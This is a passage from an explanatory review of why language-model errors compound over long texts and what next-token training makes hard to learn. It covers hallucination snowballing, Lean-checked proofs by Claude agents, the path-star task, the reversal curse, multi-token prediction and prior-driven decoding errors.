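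They argue that e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates, so the result depends on the key tokens. They use an estimate from earlier research that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. A 1,000-token text would then have 90 key tokens. If the model has a 1% chance of getting each of those wrong and makes no other errors, the whole text is correct about 40% of the time.

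What happens in longer texts depends on how the number of key tokens grows:

| Key tokens as the text grows | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 9% of the text (90, then 900) | 40% | 0.01% |
| Grow with the square root of length (90, then 285) | 40% | 6% |
| Stop at 90 | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour slow growth or a ceiling for k, reasoning that even a book involves a limited number of critical decisions. But the evidence they cite measures these decisions as a share of the text. If that share is the same in long texts as in short ones, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. They call the share "small and stable" in one place and assume in another that it shrinks.

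They call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The framework explains how a model could write long, coherent texts despite frequent small slips. It also describes how such a text can fail when a wrong key token commits the model to a false premise and the following tokens fit that premise.

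### What next-token training guarantees

These models all assume an error rate. Other theoretical work examines what error rate training should produce and whether the damage should grow with length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, find that the answer depends on the *model class*, the set of all distributions over texts that a network of a given design could represent.

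If the class of candidate models includes the true distribution, errors should not build up as the text grows longer. A 2024 result limits the gap between the learned distribution and the true one, and the limit depends on the number of training documents and the size of the class, but not on the length of the documents. For example, if the class contains a million models and training uses 100,000 documents, then for any score of text quality between 0 and 1, there is a 99% probability that the learned model's average score is at most 0.02 below that of real text. This holds whether documents have 100 tokens or 100,000.

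By the chain rule, the log losses of a document's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole document, so training a model to predict single tokens also trains it to fit whole documents. A longer document gives the model more chances to make mistakes, but also more predictions to learn from.

The guarantee fails when the class does not include the true distribution, which is the realistic case for text from the entire internet. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap by the squared *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. In bad cases, training on log loss picks a model whose squared distance from the true distribution is larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to the length of the text. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen model's is 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens and 1 for texts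 of 10,000, ignoring a constant factor.

Minimizing log loss can select the wrong model because log loss penalizes some errors out of proportion. If a model matches real text almost perfectly but gives zero probability to one rare token that does occur, its log loss is infinite, so training instead selects a mediocre model that never gives zero probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a different way of fitting the model would keep errors from growing with length, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. Any method that adds up a separate penalty for each token multiplies the error by a factor at least proportional to length. They also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no computationally efficient method can do much better, even for a simplified class of models.

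This theory predicts that errors compound more in a model that is too small for its task, such as a weak student trained on a strong teacher's output. This is consistent with the finding by Pipis and colleagues that distilled models loop far more than their teachers. But the theory compares a model's text with real text, not with the truth. A model that imitated people perfectly would still make more mistakes in a book than in a paragraph, because people do.

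*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result from a stronger assumption. The paper defines success as ending within some tolerance of the right text, and paraphrases can count as equivalent. It assumes that adding tokens never brings a text closer to the right one. If every step also carries at least a fixed chance of a fatal error, the probability of success falls at least exponentially with length. This is a more general form of LeCun's conclusion and depends on the same premise, so a model that writes a wrong product and then corrects it would still count as having failed.

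The paper is more useful on checking. A checker that finds and replaces a mistake stops it from affecting later text, but how soon the checker can do this depends on the task. In computer code, most mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a number where text is required, break a rule that can be checked against nearby code. In a poem, whether a word works may depend on lines not yet written. Majumdar also argues that errors spread further in poems than in code, but the bounds for both are exponential in length, and without their constants they don't show which is worse.

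### What experiments have found

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested whether text gets worse as a model continues more of its own writing. The mismatch between training on real text and generating from the model's own text, called exposure bias, did reduce quality, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer. Human raters agreed. The models seemed able to recover from a distorted beginning, and the paper concluded that the problem might be overestimated. The models were small by current standards, and the paper measured quality, diversity and consistency, but not truth.

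*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern for factual errors. The team wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

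Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT model answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. These answers were often wrong, and the models then justified them with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT identified 67%.

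Those errors arose because the first token committed the model to an answer, not because the model lacked knowledge. The most natural continuation of "No" is a reason for "No". Raising the temperature did not help, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did, because the model then worked through the problem before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on the prime numbers and 30% or less on the flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

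Reasoning models now work through a problem before answering by default, so this error is mostly gone, but they can still make a mistake partway through their reasoning. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for such mistakes in models including Gemma 4, several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, science and programming questions. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's uncertainty about each token, then compared predictions based on the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of reasoning with predictions based on all of it.

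In 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, an opening part of the text predicted failure better than the full text. Thoria and colleagues call this *committed failure*, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and the rest of its reasoning adds no useful information. In the other nine, the full text predicted failure best, which suggests that the model stayed uncertain to the end, a pattern they call *persistent uncertainty*.

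The distinction between the two kinds of failure matters to anyone who tries to catch errors by asking a model the same question several times. After an early commitment, the model may repeat the same wrong answer each time, so that agreement between the answers looks like confidence. But the evidence for two kinds of failure is thin. The average advantage of the opening stretch was 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The advantage was positive in all 14 committed cases, but a case had to show a positive advantage to get that label.

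Two other experiments that Thoria and colleagues describe suggest limits to self-correction. In one, from 2026, researchers could read a reasoning model's final answer from its internal activity well before the model wrote it. In the other, from 2025, changing a model's internal activity redirected its answer most effectively before it had committed to one. Some of the checking in a long chain of reasoning may therefore come after the model has settled on its answer. Duan and colleagues' study of loops showed that a sentence opening with "Wait" can also lead back to the same idea.

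### A proof with a checker

In August 2026, Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a text far longer than any in these experiments. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes their proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities, but people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

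The agents generated about six billion tokens. By LeCun's formula, a 50% chance of getting them all right would require an error rate of about one in nine billion. The agents were far less accurate than that. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The work succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that divides a theorem into smaller statements and records which ones depend on which. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the ones it depends on, and Lean checked each proof. The finished proof uses about 29,500 theorems.

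Checking each piece keeps errors from accumulating in the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's attempt at each theorem succeeds half the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 29,500 first attempts are right is about 1 in 10⁸⁸⁸⁰. If the agents retry each theorem whose proof Lean rejects, they need about 59,000 attempts in total, so errors add work in proportion to the length of the whole proof.

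Lean can reject a faulty proof, but the rejection doesn't show that the statement itself is false. In the run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents reviewed each other's statements to avoid wasted work. The timeline includes several false statements. On the last morning, a reviewer passed a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about.

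The timeline also shows that self-correction is uneven. At 5:51 that afternoon, an agent cancelled a factor from the wrong side of an equation, then noticed the error and redid the step. At 8:25, Claude discovered that it had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier review, but only after another agent had objected. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they are evidence that reasoning models can correct themselves, but they don't show how often this happens.

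Anthropic repeated the proof with a newer model, without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents finished it in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long. The agents had only general tools, a shared database and a grader that checked their Lean files. They did have a head start of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

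Both runs followed a known route, since the first worked from a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof and the second started from milestones along it. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" compared with discovery. The result does show, though, that autoregressive models with a real error rate can produce a correct text of millions of lines if something reliable rejects their mistakes as they go.

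### Prose without a checker

Nothing comparable to Lean exists for a biography or a news summary, where a false sentence can be as grammatical as a true one. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models with up to 32 billion parameters write long factual answers without searching for information or reasoning first. A Claude model with web search then judged whether each claim had support.

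A false claim made another false claim more likely to follow. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect remained when Chakrabarti counted only answers that mixed true and false claims, to avoid simply comparing hard topics with easy ones.

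The larger model was still much more accurate. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures imply a chance of about 50% after a false claim. If each claim is a step in the two-state model, with e = 29% and r = 50%, about 63% of claims should be true in the long run, and the measured share on the same set of topics was 65%. At this scale, errors cluster, but the model often returns to true claims.

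Despite this recovery, the share of false claims rose from the beginning of an answer to the end. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it started at 11% and rose by about 150%, which implies roughly 28% by the end. For the smallest model, it started at 63% and rose by 14%, to about 72%. Chakrabarti describes this as reliability getting worse with size. The larger model's rise was steeper, about 17 percentage points against 9, but its answers still ended with a far smaller share of false claims than the smaller model's answers began with.

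Compounding may not be the only reason errors become more common later in a biography. A biography usually starts with the best-known facts, such as the subject's profession, and reaches obscure ones later, so a model could make more errors towards the end even if no mistake caused another.

Chakrabarti tried to isolate the cause by intervening after the first false claim. A stronger model processed the same text token by token. Where the two models' predictions differed sharply, the program shifted probability away from the tokens on which the difference was most unusual, while keeping the average difference the same. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Intervening only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. This is good evidence that the later errors were avoidable, but weaker evidence that the first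 error caused them, because part of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

The writing model's own uncertainty gave little warning. It rose sharply at the first false claim but fell by half within a single token, because the words that follow a false name are easy to predict. Little then prompts the model to go back. Looking up each claim before writing the next would provide an outside check, as Lean does for a proof, but a web page can contain the same mistake.

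## What left-to-right training makes hard to learn

A checker helps only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. On some simple tasks, a model trained on next-token prediction still guesses at its first token, even after hundreds of thousands of examples.

By the chain rule, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. But computing the right probabilities may take a network too long, and even when a network could compute them quickly, training may fail to find that network.

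### Why the order of writing changes the cost

Multiplying 33,333,333 by 3 gives 99,999,999, while 33,333,334 times 3 is 100,000,002. The numbers being multiplied by 3 differ only in their last digit, but the products differ from the first digit. A model that writes the product from left to right must therefore work out every carry before it writes anything.

A product is much easier to write starting from the last digit. To multiply a number ending in 34 by 3, the model computes 3 × 4 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Then it computes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, writes 0 and carries 1. Each step uses one digit and one carry. The chain rule holds for both orders, but the first token takes far more computation when the model starts with the leading digit.

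Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when the training sums had their digits in reverse order.

A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, whether the token is "the" or the first digit of a 50-digit product. If the computation needed to predict a token keeps growing with the size of the problem, a network of fixed size eventually can't do it in one pass.

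Some questions about whole texts take a lot of computation to answer, even when a model can compute each next-token probability quickly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". An exact answer requires a sum over every text that could come before that word. For a ten-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ possible beginnings. Sampling a thousand texts gives a fair estimate if the ending is common, but not if it is rare. Finding the single most probable complete text can also be hard, according to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026). This matters for planning, because the best first word may depend on which endings it makes likely.

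### Texts that are easy to check but hard to predict

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that for some kinds of text the next token itself is too expensive to predict. Their texts consist of a logical formula followed by a solution. One formula is

(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)

and one solution is 1101, which makes A, B and D true and C false. Checking a solution takes a single pass through the formula.

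Suppose a model has read the formula and must predict the first digit of the solution, where all solutions are equally likely. Of the 16 ways to fill in the four variables, 11 satisfy the formula and 8 of those make A true, so the right probability for a 1 is 8/11, or about 73%. A program can list 16 cases, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰, which is too many to list.

Even telling whether that probability is above zero is hard. We can turn any formula into a new one, "either S is false, or the original formula holds", where S is a new variable. The new formula always has a solution, since S can be false, but a solution can begin with S true only if the original formula has a solution. A model that could always tell whether a solution can begin with S true could therefore decide whether any formula has a solution, which is the standard example of a hard problem. Lin and colleagues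 extend the proof to models that get the probabilities right only to within a constant factor.

Their proof assumes that *NP* is not contained in *P/poly*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly with an advice table, whose size is limited in the same way and whose contents may depend only on the input's length. A model's parameters act as such a table. The definition doesn't limit the work spent preparing the table, so more data or computing power during training would not help. The model would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the text's length.

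OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not contradict this assumption. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a restricted version of the formula problem, takes exponential time. Lin and colleagues need only that solving 3-SAT takes longer than any fixed power of the length, which can be true even if a method is faster than exponential. If a method took 2^√n steps for n variables, 10,000 variables would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, also notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. The new algorithm doesn't make formulas faster to solve in practice either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

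The theorem concerns the hardest cases as texts grow without limit, so a large enough model could still handle every formula up to some fixed length. Lin and colleagues do not know whether most easily checked kinds of text cause the same difficulty. Ordinary prose rarely contains a search problem of this kind, but puzzles, timetables and proofs often do.

Filtering a model's output can have the same effect. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) starts with an efficient next-token model and keeps only the texts that pass a quick check. If P differs from NP, then for some models and checks, no efficient next-token model can write exactly the texts that remain. A program can still produce them by generating texts and discarding failures until one passes, as Lean did with the attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it may need very many attempts.

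### Written steps as added computation

Lin and colleagues also describe a way around this limit, which is to let the model write symbols that the reader never sees. An author who picks the assignment 1101 first and then writes a formula that it satisfies never has to search for a solution. A model can do the same if it writes the hidden symbols before the visible text, but writing them afterward adds no power.

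When a user supplies the formula, the model can't choose the solution first. A hidden draft then helps only by giving the model room to search for a solution, and for the hardest formulas the draft may have to be impractically long.

To multiply, a model can write the digits from last to first in a draft, then copy them out in the usual order. Each token of the draft adds another full run of the network, and later runs can use the partial results stored in the text. This explains much of the benefit of reasoning models on arithmetic. It also explains why the yes-or-no questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues became easier when the models worked through them before answering.

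With enough written steps, a language model can in principle carry out any computation. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) by making models imitate a very simple computer. The computer reads two symbols at the front of a string, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols to the end, and moves forward by one symbol. A version with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can run any algorithm. An automated search found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply every rule correctly at a temperature of zero.

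Even untrained networks with random parameters could simulate a universal computer, once the researchers had trained a separate translator between the computer's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not expand what it can compute in principle. Their result assumes unlimited text for memory and an unlimited number of steps. Under those assumptions, it rules out the claim that autoregressive models can never perform a given computation, but it does not show that an ordinary prompt will get them to perform it.

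### The path-star task

A computation that is easy to run can still be hard to learn from examples. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time, and running one takes little computation. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn all such machines from examples, even when the examples come with next-symbol labels. This limit also applies to training neural networks to match those labels.

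Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a failure on a task that is easy in every other respect. They gave a model a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central point. The numbered points are *nodes*, and the links between them are *edges*. Here is a small example:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, then gives the start, 4, and a goal, such as 7. The model has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. A person would work back from 7, finding the edge "2 7", then "8 2", then "4 8", and then write out the path from 4 to 7.

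Teacher forcing lets the model avoid this work on almost every token. To predict the node after 8, it only needs to find the edge that starts with 8, because the true path in its input already ends in 8. It can find the node after 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Only 8, the first step away from the centre, requires tracing the arm, because three edges start with 4.

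That leaves one token per example, the first node, from which the network can learn the whole method. Suppose the network could perform any of ten different lookups at each of five steps. Only one of the 100,000 combinations predicts the first node better than chance. A nearly right combination doesn't reduce the loss, so gradient descent can't use the loss to move toward the right one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for a pretrained GPT-2 Large, as the percentage of paths that were entirely correct:

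| Graph | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Training without the true path | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model never did better than guessing, though it had learned the shortcut. When the researchers forced it to start down a randomly chosen arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Mamba, a non-transformer network, failed in the same way.

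The models went wrong at the first step, rather than through compounding errors. When given the correct first node, a small transformer remained accurate even on paths of length 40. A program that let the model back up and retry could not have fixed the problem, because the model's guess about which arm to try was no better than chance.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested "training without the true path", which replaces the path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens but still trains it to predict every node. The model could no longer use the shortcut of looking up an edge from the previous node. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards, which supports the explanation that the shortcut had been absorbing the training signal. But the method failed on larger graphs, and two smaller networks trained from scratch almost never learned the task this way.

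Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to fiction. In a novel with a double agent, the author decides the true purpose of a betrayal before writing the betrayal scene. A model trained on the finished book can learn to predict the later explanation from the earlier scenes without learning that the explanation shaped them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text or very large models.

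### A dispute over the cause

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated the experiment and confirmed the failure, but found that teacher forcing was not enough to explain it. Small models could not predict the first node even when it was the only token they had to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan report the same result and interpret it as support for their account, since the shortcut reduces the task to learning that one token.

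Changing the prompt's layout made a large difference. When the edges of each arm stayed together and the question came before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded at each size from two to five arms. But this change makes the task too easy, because the model can find the answer by looking back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Models that read the shuffled edges in both directions provide stronger evidence. A larger model of this kind succeeded in 91% to 100% of runs when its training data showed the same graph with different goals.

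In a follow-up, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got models with an ordinary causal mask to learn the shuffled version on small graphs. Several separate changes worked:

- hiding or replacing some nodes of the true path in the input
- naming any node on the correct arm as the goal, not just the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees, then testing on plain arms

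According to Frydenlund, each change gives the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes only two steps from the centre, the model can learn to trace a short path first and then a longer one. Some of the changes leave the shortcut fully available, so the shortcut alone does not prevent learning. In another experiment, models had to list each arm's first and last node before answering. They identified both sets of nodes but could not match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arms from shuffled edges, not planning.

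Both accounts agree that the true path in the input makes the later nodes too easy to predict, which leaves too little to teach the backward search. Frydenlund shows that this problem comes from the training examples and that next-token prediction can succeed with better ones. Natural text probably contains easy versions of many problems, which weakens the case for a general flaw. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training learns long searches well.

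Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept the ordinary loss but changed the training text. Before the difficult choice, they inserted a preview, a later piece of the path enclosed between two special markers. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of length 5, this raised accuracy from chance to 100%, even when the model wrote no preview at test time. With two arms of length 10, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model wrote no preview and rose to 91% when it wrote one first. On a harder task, tracing an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a 15-point graph, random previews raised accuracy from 27% to 48%.

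Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues later got a very different result in *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically* (2025), where they made a transformer memorise the edges of one large path-star graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The transformer learned to find the first step towards goals it had not trained on. It had apparently stored the nodes of each arm close together in its internal representations, so a search of many steps became a single comparison. The same kind of search can therefore be hard to learn when the facts are in the prompt and easy when they are in the parameters.

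### The reversal curse

A model's recall of a fact stored in its parameters also depends on the order in which the training text presented the parts of that fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, further trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by an invented film title. The model often completed the statement in the order it had trained on, but could not name the director when given the film.

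| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The failure was less severe with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son. When the prompt itself contained the fact, the models could easily reverse it.

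Next-token training explains why the two directions come apart. After "Daphne Barrington is the director of", the loss rewards a high probability for the film. Nothing in that sentence asks the model to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the film. In principle, probability theory connects the two, since

P(name | film) = P(film | name) × P(name) / P(film)

But to use this formula, a model would have to try every name it might give and compare the results, which is a sum over possibilities like the one for texts that end in "love". The network does not carry out this search in a single run, so it needs parameters that produce the name directly from the film, and training on the sentence did not create them.

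Berglund and colleagues argue that a model trained on "A is B" should learn more than that statement. They reason that documents stating "A is B" are more likely than others to also state "B is A", so a good predictor should have learned the connection.

Later papers attribute the reversal curse to different causes. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, attribute it to the fixed order of prediction, and found that training a model to predict the same text in many orders reduced the problem. Some models that fill in text in any order were designed for the same purpose. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute it to the network's internal representations, which differ for the same entity depending on whether the sentence starts from it or leads to it.

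The simplest remedy is to change the data. Models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model write out such inferences and added them to the training text, which improved its answers to reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) added only statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion parameters then answered 40% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. That is still far from reliable, but it shows that autoregressive models can learn to reverse a fact without training on the reversed statement.

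Most of these experiments use invented facts and small models. Commercial models are trained on text that states well-known facts in both orders, which probably hides the problem more for famous people than for obscure ones. A reasoning model can also propose candidates and check each in the direction it learned, but only if it proposes the right one.

### Planning inside models

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways a model could prepare for later tokens. It might do extra work at one position only to help at a later one, or the work that helps at the current position might also help later. To tell these apart, they trained models so that an error at a later token could not change the calculations at earlier positions. These models did worse on an artificial task that required preparation, so normally trained models were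 doing some work in advance. On ordinary text, small models lost little, which suggests that most of the benefit was a by-product. The amount of work done only for later tokens rose with model size.

Anthropic found a clear case of Claude 3.5 Haiku preparing a rhyme in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

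They then changed those features to see whether the line would change. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line about freeing the carrot from the garden's green, which made sense but did not rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The intervention worked at the end of the first line, where the plan seems to form.

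This is strong evidence that next-token predictors don't simply improvise, because the model had selected a target several words ahead and written towards it. But one line of verse is a short distance to plan, and Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Tests on other models found less planning. Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same kind of poem to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and found that it improvised the rhyme. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. Post-training refined the pretrained model's planning but did not create it.

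Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model has not yet written, such as "accountant". The larger models had internal features that represented the coming word and caused the choice of article. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

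These results fit the path-star experiments better than they first appear to. Ordinary text contains rhymes, articles and sentence structures of many sizes and degrees of difficulty, so a model can learn to look one word ahead before it learns to look ten ahead. Path-star graphs of a fixed size don't let a model learn in these steps. This is an inference from Frydenlund's explanation, and no experiment has yet tested it directly on natural text.

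### Predicting several tokens at once

*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to look further ahead by asking it, at every position, for several of the following tokens. The network has a separate output stage for each distance, and the training program adds up the log losses:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Here L₁ is the ordinary next-token loss, L₂ is the loss for the token after that, and so on.

In ordinary training on the small star graph, the model learns to predict 8 after the first 4. In three-token training, it learns to predict 8, 2 and 7 at the same position. Because 8 isn't in its input yet, the model can't find 2 by looking up the edge that starts with 8, but it can look up the edge that ends at the goal, 7. That lookup is the first step of the backward search. Frydenlund tested several losses of this kind. The best one trained the model to rank the remaining nodes of the path in order,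 ahead of all other nodes. It made small graphs learnable but, like the other methods, stopped working on larger ones.

On real text, the gains are clearest in code. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained some 13-billion-parameter models to predict one token ahead and others to predict several. The models trained to predict several solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of programming tasks. The benefit grew with model size, and training took no longer.

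DeepSeek-V3, a large open model released in December 2024, was trained to predict only one extra token beyond the next one. Its developers gave the extra token's loss a weight of 0.3 for most of the training and 0.1 after that, so next-token prediction remained the main objective. They also kept the extra output stage for speculative decoding, which accepted 85% to 90% of that stage's guesses and made text generation about 1.8 times as fast.

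Multi-token prediction changes what the network learns but not how it generates text. In the method of Gloeckle and colleagues, each output stage predicts its token without access to the others' predictions, so using all the predictions at once could produce mismatched combinations such as "blue rose". A program can drop the extra stages after training or use them to draft tokens for checking.

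## When familiar wording beats the correct answer

A model that has learned a task can still fail on some examples because the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, shows how this happens:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output), the *prior*, measures how common a text is, regardless of the prompt. P(input | output), the *likelihood*, measures how well that text would account for the prompt. A common answer that fits the prompt badly can therefore be more probable than a rare answer that fits it perfectly.

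*Rot-13*, a cipher that people use online to hide spoilers, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and the last word is "bjy". The correct answer is "owl", but suppose "own" is 10,000 times as probable at the end of that sentence. If the model is slightly unsure of the cipher and gives "own" a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into "bjy", seeing "bjy" cuts the odds for "own" by a factor of 1,000. That still leaves "own" 10 times as probable as "owl", so the model is likely to give the wrong answer.

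| Chance the model gives to "own" becoming "bjy" | Resulting probability of "owl" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

The prior has no effect only if the model has mastered the cipher, as in the last row. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because it never picks an answer with a probability of 9%.

### Embers of Autoregression

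The owl sentence comes from a real test, in which GPT-4 wrote "own". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such errors from the way developers train language models, then looked for them in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argue that a good text predictor should behave roughly as if it multiplied a prior by a likelihood, but they don't claim that a model literally does this.

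They took 100 sentences from a news site as probable answers. To make improbable ones, they replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the order, which produced strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Every task had a fixed rule, so the probability of the answer should not have mattered. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
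|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin, a word game that rearranges letters | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the last task the improbable answers were rare words rather than shuffled sentences, and the gap was much smaller.

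McCoy and colleagues also changed a single word in ordinary sentences. In one, they replaced "changed" with "chanted", so the correct decoding was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Both models produced the familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

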